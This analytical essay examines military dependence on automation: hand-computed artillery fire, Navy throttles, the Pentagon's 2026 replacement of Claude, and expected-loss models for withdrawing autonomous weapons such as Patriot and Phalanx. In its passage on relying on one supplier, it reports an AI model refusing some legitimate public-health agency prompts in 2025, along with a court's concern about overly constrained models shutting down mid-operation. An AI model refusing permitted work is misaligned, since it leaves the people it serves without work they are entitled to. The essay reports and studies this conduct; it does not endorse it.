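Next, the staff look up the barrel angle for the target's range in a printed firing table for that shell and propellant charge. Without air, a shell fired at speed *v* and angle *θ* would travel *v*² sin 2*θ* ÷ *g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, but air resistance can cut that distance by more than half, and no simple formula accounts for it. The staff then correct for wind, air density, propellant temperature, barrel wear and any difference in height. A target 10,000 metres away and 100 metres above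 the guns needs roughly ten extra mils of elevation. If the first shell lands 200 metres short, they look up the angle for 10,200 metres and fire again.

A computer starts from the same information. It simulates the shell's flight in small steps, applying gravity, drag and wind at each one, and adjusts the aim until the simulated shell hits the target. This takes seconds, and the computer can send the result straight to the guns. The aim will still be wrong if the observer reports the wrong place. Staff who also keep a paper chart can check the computer's answer against a separate one, which would expose a mistyped coordinate or an old weather report.

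The US Army published a full manual on computing cannon fire by hand in 2016, so the method was still part of its doctrine then. The manual is weak evidence that soldiers practice the method, since the Navy had a rule on daily celestial navigation that was neglected. There seem to be no confirmed public figures on how many hours American artillery schools now spend teaching hand computation, or how many batteries could pass a timed test with the computer off. The available evidence therefore doesn't show whether American artillery has kept or lost the skill.

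Calculating artillery fire by hand would be a cheaper skill to maintain than landing on a carrier manually. Crews need only a chart, some plotting tools and firing tables, and they can practise in a classroom. The tables are the part most likely to disappear unnoticed. If an army buys a new shell and supplies its ballistic data only as software, even an expert crew cannot calculate by hand how to aim it. A howitzer that normally finds its own position and direction also needs sights and a crew who can line it up with them.

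### Why the throttles came back

The deadly *McCain* collision clearly helped the Navy move away from touchscreens. They had been in service for years without a major incident while sailors found ways to cope with them, as gCaptain describes, and the Navy surveyed the fleet only after people had died. But accidents can also push a service towards automation. After the Second World War, landings caused nearly half of all naval aviation accidents, so the Navy kept looking for machines to help with them. The *McCain* collision counted against the touchscreens because investigators found fault with them. A crash caused by a pilot flying without Precision Landing Mode would be an argument for using the mode more.

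Users' preferences fit the outcomes better. Sailors overwhelmingly wanted levers, while carrier pilots like the landing software so much that one told Seck only one person in the air wing did not love it. These preferences probably reflect how well each system worked. Sailors gave up little by going back to levers, whereas pilots who went back to unaided landings would miss the wires more often and arrive more tired. There are too few cases to separate the effect of users' preferences from the effect of performance, and the Navy had good reason to listen to both groups.

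The throttles were also easier and cheaper to restore, because engineers could add them to an existing console. Restoring carrier qualification would require ships that cost over $1 million a day and, later, a different aircraft. If nobody has reversed the Navy's decision to end it by 2045, these obstacles may well be the reason, though they cannot explain why the Navy made that decision in 2025, when it still had suitable aircraft.

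Lost skill has not yet stopped the Navy from reversing any of these choices. Sailors did not have to relearn how to use a lever, and the Navy still has plenty of fighter pilots who landed T-45s on carriers as students. The number of these pilots now falls every year. If 15% leave annually, as in the earlier turnover example, about 9% of those serving in 2025 will remain when the last T-45s are due to retire in 2040.

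## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In 2026, the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Anthropic's Claude. The Navy, by comparison, has until about 2040 to change its mind about unaided carrier landings. American forces were also about to use Claude in a war with Iran, so the removal is a useful test of whether a military can follow an order to stop using an AI system it relies on.

### The dispute and the order

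The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command", according to a statement in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for such warfare and thought surveillance law had not kept up with AI, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records.

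On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and did so formally on 3 March. He still expected Anthropic to provide its services for up to six months, according to Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

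Twelve days before the order, the Pentagon had not publicly settled on dropping Claude. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying that everything was "on the table", but "there'll have to be an orderly replacement" if the Pentagon cut ties. The US District Court for the Northern District of California notes that the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic just after the ban. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had repeatedly offered to help remove Claude if the Pentagon wanted a different supplier. A force whose supplier went bankrupt or walked away would have had a harder time making the switch.

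### What Claude did inside Maven

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a CSET researcher and former Pentagon official, said Claude worked more like a chatbot than an agent acting alone. It sat "on top" of existing software and appeared only in tightly controlled places. It had no connection to "effectors", meaning weapons and anything else that acts on the physical world, so it could summarise reports about a missile launcher but could not fire at it.

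In CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, a source familiar with the work similarly said that Claude's main task was to search large numbers of intelligence reports for patterns, summarise them and find relevant information faster than an analyst could. Kane and Chaudhry describe a larger role, generating and prioritising targets. The two descriptions may overlap, because software that determines which reports an analyst reads first has some influence on which targets the analyst considers.

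If Claude had been switched off, weapons and the underlying software would have kept working, but staff would have had to do more of the reading themselves or find another model to do it. No other approved model was ready. Claude was the only language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks until OpenAI signed a deal, within hours of the blacklisting, to put its own models there.

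### From February to October

The deadlines in the table come mainly from memos obtained for Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban, with six months to phase Claude out |
| 6 March | A memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allows 180 days, until 2 September |
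| 17 March | The Pentagon's AI chief says it will take more than a month to start the move |
| 2 April | A second Davies memo allows another 180 days, until 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order |
| 10 September | A senior official says about 90% of the work has moved |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Paperwork caused some of the delay. Davies's second memo was almost identical to the first and gave everyone 27 more days. The Air Force then took seven weeks to produce an order less than a page long.

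Claude also stayed in use during the bombing. Cameron Stanley, the AI chief, was referring to the products then supporting operations in Iran when he gave his estimate of more than a month in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The 38-day air campaign had begun in late February, so it ended in early April, before the move could start on his timetable. The case is therefore weak evidence about withdrawal, because the Pentagon gave the order around the start of a war but apparently did not make the staff fighting it work without Claude.

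The Pentagon also left itself a way to keep Claude longer. Under a Pentagon memo, Davies could grant exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances" for critical activities with no viable alternative, according to *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026). Under the same memo, officials had to remove Claude from nuclear weapons and missile defence systems first. Nobody seems to have published how many exemptions Davies granted, if any.

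It is uncertain when Maven itself stopped using Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In March, a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times cited unnamed sources who said Claude remained in use despite the ban and that parts of Maven would need rebuilding. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) described the Pentagon as still testing replacements across its classified systems in June.

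These accounts could all be true if Maven switched in early summer or before other classified systems did. Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts, since Michael wanted the move to look nearly finished and some of the unnamed sources wanted to keep Claude. No date has been published, so "months ago" can't be checked.

Reports also differ on how late the Pentagon finished. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean account of the BBC's story, puts the delay at about two months and attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) puts the delay at more than a month, which fits better because 5 October is 39 days after Hegseth's original deadline. Under the second memo, the Pentagon was at most six days late.

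The courts could still overturn the designation. In August the district court struck down Hegseth's action under one of the two laws he had used, ruling that it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld his action under the other law by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will not have to buy Claude again, since nobody disputes the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers.

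### What slowed the switch

Every replacement had to pass a security review before it could run on a classified network. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models was simple, but Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a new system in place of an old one could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon says it finished the whole replacement in just over seven months. It may have gone faster because it was replacing one component of systems that already had approval, and because the defence secretary was demanding it. Staff skill had little to do with this part of the delay, since even the best analysts would have had to wait for certification.

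Developers also had to rebuild what they had made around Claude. Maven contained prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon stood to lose agents they had created to sift through large amounts of data. A prompt adjusted for months to suit one model may work badly with another.

Contractors first had to find out which of their software used Claude. Software companies subcontract to one another, so the user of an application may not know that it depends on an Anthropic product. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that companies may struggle to prove their software contains no open-source code from Anthropic. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to report every use by 1 August and gave them another month to remove what they found. Smaller companies could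 start sooner. Ten defence start-ups backed by one investment firm were replacing Claude in their military work within about a week of the ban, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

Many users preferred Claude. One IT contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same in the hope of a settlement. That hope had some basis. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary called Anthropic "back on the right side" in September, but Michael restated the designation a day later.

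By then, Michael was saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. The rival models had changed since March, so both he and the contractor could be right. A blind comparison on the same intelligence reports would settle which model does better, but nobody appears to have published one.

The switch also made some of what users had learned useless. Every model fails in its own ways, and people who had used Claude for months knew which prompts it handled badly and which answers to double-check. Kahn feared that there would at first be "a slightly heightened risk of automation bias", because people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. People with heavily customised workflows had the most to relearn.

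She is making a forecast, and no public figures compare error rates before and after the change. The loss of skill she describes is still the clearest in the case, and replacing the model caused it. The Pentagon may continue to cause such losses if it keeps to its 30-day target for adopting new models, because analysts who change models that often may never learn any of them well.

### Queries in Excel and the effect on operations

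A little of the work went back to people. An official told Reuters that staff were in some cases using tools such as Microsoft Excel to query large datasets by hand, a task they had previously done with Claude. This work is only partly manual, since a spreadsheet automates much of it. Like the Ukrainian gunners who returned to standard shells, the staff could fall back on something they already had.

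Nobody seems to have reported how many offices did this, how much longer the queries took, or whether the staff stopped once new models arrived. For a time, some offices had the same people and data but had lost their usual model. Logging how long each query took before and after the change would have measured their dependence directly, with little effort.

Officials and Palantir say that operations did not suffer. Michael told reporters that the transition had "been great". Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a television interview on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir has a commercial interest in this claim, because its Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion and Sankar says the ability to switch models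 has driven its commercial growth. Palantir also still works with Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*).

The complaints to Reuters about waste and lost productivity date from March, when the move had barely begun, so they don't contradict what Michael and Sankar said about how it ended. Neither man gave measurements. Avoiding affecting operations was also easier once the air campaign was over, because a staff that takes twice as long on a report in June may delay nothing important.

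### Relying on one supplier and relying on AI

A unit depends on a vendor if it does a task much worse without one company's product, and on automation if it does the task much worse without any such product. The removal of Claude tested the Pentagon's dependence on a vendor. The Pentagon passed, though it needed about seven months and a cooperative supplier.

Michael acknowledged that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the dispute. Hegseth had shown how strong that reliance was when he met Anthropic on 24 February. He said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers to choose from, but also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force the company to provide Claude without its restrictions.

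The appeals court's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no backdoor into its deployed models and no technical means of enforcing its usage rules on the Pentagon. Both can be true, because training can lead a model to refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon was using a different version, built for national security work.

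The Pentagon's remedy is to use several models. According to Sankar, it now has some from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which an organisation can run on its own computers without the developer's continuing help. Suppose that each of three suppliers has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and that these failures are independent. The chance of losing all three is then

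0.05³ = 0.000125

or about one in 8,000, compared with one in 20 for a single supplier. But suppose there is also a 2% chance that something takes out every model together, such as an attack on the network they run on. The chance of having no model is then still slightly above 2%, however many suppliers the Pentagon adds. The percentages are invented, but they show why a second supplier is a poor substitute for a manual fallback.

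Adding suppliers may even reduce the practice staff need to work without AI, because it makes AI seem safe to rely on. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring work into the office unless they had put it through AI at least once. The official reasonably wanted them to learn a new skill, but the rule also ensures that they never produce finished work without AI.

Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. This is a supplier's claim about its own product, but if it is even roughly right, a headquarters that lost all its models would need dozens of extra planners or would have to plan far fewer strikes. On this account, operations continued unharmed because other models took over from Claude, and the staff's ability to work without a model went untested.

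The staff had also had little time to lose their old skills. Claude reached classified networks in late 2024, a little over a year before the order. At 15% turnover a year, about four in five of the staff in February 2026 would have started before it arrived. The contractor who praised Claude to Reuters said that the Pentagon's IT staff had only just "gotten operators comfortable using AI". Some of those operators may have been rusty at reading raw reports, since the experiments on skill decay found losses within months. But they had done it before and could probably have relearned it quickly. If the staff had used language models for ten years, most of them would never have worked any other way.

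Maven also stayed in place throughout. Michael's 90% figure refers to work that had moved to other suppliers' models, most of it presumably still on the same platforms. The Pentagon has not tried to replace Palantir. Doing so would be a harder test of vendor dependence, because Maven has already replaced several older systems. Analysts also kept the image-recognition software that Maven used before it had a language model, so removing Claude gave them no reason to practise the work this software had taken over.

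## Whether a commander can withdraw an autonomous weapon during a war

The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude, even though other models were available. A commander whose missile battery has just shot down a friendly aircraft may have hours to decide what to do, and rarely has a different kind of battery to replace it with. The commander can leave the software in control, restrict it, or give control to a crew that may never have done the job.

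### What the rules require

In February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. The last, "governable", requires that it be able to disengage a misbehaving AI system. The Pentagon repeats that principle in Directive 3000.09 and adds rules for every autonomous weapon the directive covers, including older ones that follow fixed rules and use no machine learning. The rule on activating and deactivating "system functions" could allow a crew to stop one function and keep the rest. Operators who supervise a weapon must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon that can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request more input from the operator.

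The directive permits autonomous weapons and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than Annett and Giordano's description of it, which is that it mandates human involvement in all engagements.

The January 2023 version of the directive still appears to be in force. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that 90 days would be enough for modest changes but that a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly in that time. By early December the Pentagon had apparently published no new version. It was moving faster on its Autonomous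 Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports new deadlines for the command, which Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier.

The memorandum does not mention the 2020 principles. It calls for military AI that is "controllable", defined as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". This wording is vaguer than the old requirement but compatible with it, because switching a system off is a corrective action. Congress may write part of the directive into law. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would require appropriate human judgement over these weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

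None of these rules sets a standard for how well a crew must perform with the system off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained on the weapon, and must review that training so that crews understand the weapon's limits, including under enemy interference. But this training covers how to use the system, and units do not have to find out how much worse they would perform without it.

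The White House clearly worries about losing a system in wartime, so it wants to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which troops depend. It also orders a training curriculum in the use of AI, but no practice in working without it. The Pentagon could close this gap in its own revision by adding one sentence that requires each unit to show once a year what it can do with the automated functions switched off.

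One passage of the directive recognises that holding fire has a downside. It says the department's aim of reducing failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A commander who switches off a faulty defence exchanges one danger for another, and simple arithmetic shows when the exchange is worthwhile.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a commander expects enemy attacks to kill 10 people next week if the automated defence works properly. A serious malfunction, such as firing on friendly aircraft or a crowded airliner, would kill 100 more. If *p* is the chance of such a malfunction during the week, expected losses with the system on are

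10 + 100*p*

With the system off, the crew must defend the area by hand, and expected losses are *M*. Withdrawal saves lives when 10 + 100*p* is greater than *M*, which means when

*p* > (*M* − 10) ÷ 100

*M* depends on how skilled the crew is and how fast the attack comes. All the numbers here are invented.

| Situation | Expected losses with the system off (*M*) | Withdraw if the chance of malfunction exceeds |
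|---|---|---|
| Slower attack, skilled crew | 14 | 4% |
| Slower attack, unskilled crew | 40 | 30% |
| Attack too fast for people, skilled crew | 38 | 28% |
| Attack too fast for people, unskilled crew | 40 | 30% |

If the commander puts the chance of malfunction at 10%, leaving the system on would lead to 20 deaths on average. Against the slower attack, a commander with a skilled crew should switch it off, which would lead to 14 deaths. With an unskilled crew, switching it off would lead to 40, so the commander should leave it on despite a one-in-ten chance that it will kill 100 people. The switch works equally well in both units. Against the fast attack, the commander should leave the system on regardless of the crew's skill.

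People who fear that lost skill makes automation hard to reverse are in effect describing the slower attack, where atrophy raises the threshold from 4% to 30%, while those who see the pace of war as the main obstacle are describing the fast attack, where even perfect training lowers the threshold by only two points. Both groups can be right about different weapons, or about the same weapon on different days. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how many of a force's automated tasks are of each type, and no armed force seems to have published such a count.

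In the model, the value of manual training depends on the speed of the attack and the chance of malfunction. Against the slower attack, manual skill saves nobody that week if the chance of malfunction is below 4%, because the system stays on anyway. At 20%, it saves 16 lives, since losses fall from 30 with the system on to 14 with it off. Against the fast attack, it never saves more than two. A military service with little training time should use it where people have time to respond to an attack and where the system is least reliable.

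Crews working by hand also make terrible mistakes. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines the Patriot shootdowns alongside three airliners that air-defence forces destroyed between 1988 and 2020. If the crew has a 3% chance of making a mistake that kills 100 people, every threshold in the table rises by three percentage points.

Skilled crews also catch some malfunctions while the system is running. If they stop half of them in time, losses with the system on fall to 10 + 50*p*, and the first threshold rises from 4% to 8%. Skill therefore reduces the losses from withdrawal and makes withdrawal necessary less often. A force with good crews might switch its weapons off less often than the table suggests and still lose fewer people.

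### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's long-range air-defence missile system. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify what the radar detects and display the results as icons at a control station. The system also sends coded queries that friendly aircraft should answer. Engineers first designed it to fight aircraft. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon spent $3 billion improving its ability to destroy ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

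During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. A Patriot system also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot responded by bombing a Patriot radar.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, still judged Patriot a substantial success. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriot appears to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, so 18% of the eleven targets it destroyed were friendly. But the board counted about 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties.

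A commander deciding whether to leave the system on instead needs to know the chance of another shootdown in the coming days. By 2 April there had been two in the first two weeks of the war. If they continued at random at an average of one a week, the chance of at least one more in the following week would be 1 − *e*⁻¹, or about 63%. This is a rough estimate based on two events, and it assumes that nobody changed anything. If enough aircraft are flying, a weapon that is very unlikely to hit any particular aircraft can still be quite likely to hit one soon.

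Even 63% would not have justified switching Patriot off completely, because each shootdown killed one or two people and unopposed missiles could have killed more. In 1991 a single Iraqi Scud that a Patriot battery failed to engage killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. If Iraq fired three missiles a week and one in ten of those not engaged killed as many people, they would kill about eight people a week, compared with one or two from friendly fire. A skilled crew could do little to make up for the missing software, because a ballistic missile travelling at 1.5 kilometres a second covers 60 kilometres in 40 seconds.

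The choice was easier for aircraft. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that Iraq's air force was on the ground, so there was "no reason ever to fire at an airplane". If he was right, the Army would have lost almost nothing by no longer engaging aircraft, and the crews' skill would not have mattered, because nobody needed to do the job by hand either.

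However, an order to ignore aircraft might not have saved either jet, because the software had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. A commander who withdraws a weapon from one type of target still relies on the machine to recognise that type, and in 2003 the machine failed to do so.

Commanders also had a cruder control. They could keep the launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes the night of the second shootdown. The launchers were on standby when a track that looked like a ballistic missile appeared. Headquarters told the battery to bring them to ready, intending only that the crew prepare. The software was still set to fire automatically, and the system fired although no one had ordered an attack. Standby had blocked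 launches without giving people back the decision to fire, so lifting it even briefly restored full automation.

### What the crews had learned

According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board blamed the poor performance of equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, the Army's inability to combine Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors, and the batteries' excessive autonomy. It said troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The board thought largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 a battery faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as finding the failure "not exactly a surprise" and as puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

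John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air-defence systems for more than 35 years, puts more weight on the people. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues, much as Bainbridge did, that a highly automated weapon needs operators with more expertise. The Army instead trained crews largely through routine drills, encouraged them to trust the software, and moved soldiers to other posts before many could become expert. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published the report, describes the causes as "a complex mix of human and machine failures". That seems fair, since even an expert crew would have had bad identification equipment.

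The Patriot case is better evidence of missing skill than of skill atrophy, because the operators, like the crew of the *McCain*, had mostly not learned the judgement they needed. They also had to use that judgement at short notice. Freedburg (2017) includes Patriot among automated systems that killed people because operators could not switch quickly enough from watching the computer to directing it.

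The campaign was too short for the Army to train Patriot crews while it was under way. Commanders could change modes, procedures and orders, but they had to use the crews they had. Ten days passed between the two shootdowns, about as long as the refresher course for infantrymen at Fort Benning in 1991. But those infantrymen had known their trade months earlier and had no other duties during the course. A Patriot crew would have had to learn a new skill while keeping its battery running day and night.

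The board recommended involving operators more, which meant new software and displays as well as training. It published that advice in January 2005, almost two years after the shootdowns.

### Guns that defend ships

Warships offer a cleaner example of an attack too fast for people. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. The Earth's curvature hides a missile flying just above the waves until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see it is roughly

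4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

where *h*₁ is the height of the radar in metres and *h*₂ the height of the missile. For a radar 20 metres up and a missile at 4 metres, this comes to about 27 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that in about 90 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres a second covers it in 30.

Phalanx fires only in the last kilometre or two of a missile's approach. In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used it against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship, US officials told CNN. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in five or six seconds. No amount of practice would let a sailor aim a gun by hand at such a target in that time, so a captain who switches Phalanx off during an attack gives up that layer of defence.

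In February 1991 a Phalanx gun hit a friendly ship by mistake. The battleship USS *Missouri* had released chaff, strips that confuse radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on the nearby frigate USS *Jarrett* was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Several rounds hit *Missouri* but killed nobody. The US Navy kept the weapon in service. This fits the model because the mistake did little harm, a missile hit could kill dozens of sailors, and there was no manual alternative.

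Some defence planners want to rely on such fast reactions further out. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *47 Seconds From Hell* describes a proposal for autonomous systems to engage most incoming missiles at 10 to 40 nautical miles, a distance that a supersonic missile can cross in under a minute. The plan would eliminate today's longer-range shots, which leave time for a second attempt. Some engagements that are now slower would therefore become fast, and a skilled crew would be less useful even if it had lost none of its skill.

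Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a law giving people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. The proposal exempts time-critical defences, which would cover a gun like Phalanx that cannot wait that long. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious error, but it is very little time to identify an ambiguous track, particularly for an operator who has never had to do so. Witnesses at a congressional hearing raised a similar concern that a person's approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI leaves so little time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

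### Withdrawing part of a weapon

Commanders rarely have to choose between full automation and none. A captain can leave the Phalanx gun off in harbour and switch it to automatic when an attack is likely. Newer versions also have a camera that lets an operator aim at small boats, so the crew can leave missiles to the machine and handle slower targets themselves. An air-defence commander can restrict automatic fire to certain areas or hours, keep friendly aircraft out of those areas, or require a person to approve every shot except those at ballistic missiles.

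Such a restriction changes the arithmetic. Take the fast attack, where full withdrawal costs 38 lives with a skilled crew and 40 with an unskilled one. Suppose the commander leaves the system in charge of missiles and gives the crew everything slower. Expected losses without a malfunction are now 12 if the crew is skilled and 18 if it isn't. Suppose also that three-quarters of the malfunction risk came from the slower targets, since friendly aircraft are among them. Partial withdrawal is then better than leaving everything on when

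10 + 100*p* > 12 + 25*p*

for the skilled crew, which is when *p* exceeds about 2.7%. For the unskilled crew, with 18 in place of 12, the threshold is about 10.7%. Both are far below the 28% and 30% for switching everything off. A commander with this option would almost never want full withdrawal, which is better for the unskilled crew only if the chance of malfunction is above 88%, and is never better for the skilled one.

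Crew skill matters more when a commander can withdraw the weapon from only part of its work. If the choice is all or nothing, the fast missiles largely determine the result and training makes little difference. If the machine keeps handling those missiles, people can do the remaining work, and the risk needed to justify handing it to a skilled crew is about a quarter of that needed for an unskilled one. Speed is a strong reason to automate the fastest part of a task, but it does not justify neglecting people's skill at the rest.

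The Patriot shootdowns show how easily this restriction can fail. If the software mistakes aircraft for missiles, leaving only missiles to the software removes much less of the risk. If it removed only a tenth of the risk instead of three-quarters, the skilled crew's threshold would rise from 2.7% to 20%. A restriction based on something the crew can check, such as the area, the hour or the position of a switch, would be more dependable than one based on the machine's own labels. It would also be less selective, because an enemy missile can come from the same direction as a returning friendly jet.

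Crews also need practice with these in-between modes. The soldiers who brought their launchers to ready on 2 April needed to know what the software would do next, which is a different skill from tracking aircraft by hand. The Pentagon's directive covers this, at least on paper, by requiring interfaces that clearly indicate which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.

### When commanders distrust a weapon

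The model assumes that a commander chooses the option with fewer expected deaths. One objection is that commanders give up a weapon they distrust even when keeping it would mean fewer expected deaths. Many officers would rather lose soldiers to the enemy than to their own missiles, and shooting down an ally's aircraft can damage the alliance as well as kill the crew. In June 2026 Senator Gallego's office published questions to Hegseth about how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous systems, and whether enemies might provoke such incidents to make the United States lose its foreign bases.

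The model can include this by giving a malfunction more weight. If a commander treats it as ten times worse, the 100 becomes 1,000 and each threshold in the first table falls to a tenth of its value. Against the slower attack, the commander then withdraws the weapon at a 0.4% chance of malfunction if the crew is skilled, and at 3% if it is unskilled. A commander who thinks the chance is 5% would withdraw with either crew, so lost skill no longer prevents withdrawal, though the crew's skill still determines how many people die afterwards. The law can also require withdrawal regardless of these thresholds, since a commander may not keep using a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers merely to avoid losing more troops.

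History offers some support for the reply. In June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered American submarines under his command in the Pacific to disable their torpedoes' magnetic exploders, which were meant to detonate the torpedoes automatically beneath an enemy ship. Too many torpedoes had exploded early or not at all. Crews fell back on the contact exploder, then discovered that it often failed when the torpedo hit a ship squarely, so the Navy had to repair that too. But the magnetic exploder was working so badly that Nimitz gave up little by disabling it, so the case doesn't show a commander accepting heavy losses. In 2003 the Army faced the harder choice with Patriot, and it kept its batteries in the field after both shootdowns.

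A commander whose unit depends on its machine may also come to distrust it too late. The commander has to estimate *p* from a few ambiguous incidents, with the crew's help. A crew that cannot do the job by hand is less likely to spot an error, for the reason Vallor gives, and a commander who dreads losing 40 people has a motive to believe that the last incident was a fluke. Dependence can therefore bias the estimate as well as raise the threshold. *M* is much easier to estimate, because a day's exercise before the war with the software off would give the commander a fair idea of whether it is closer to 14 or to 40.
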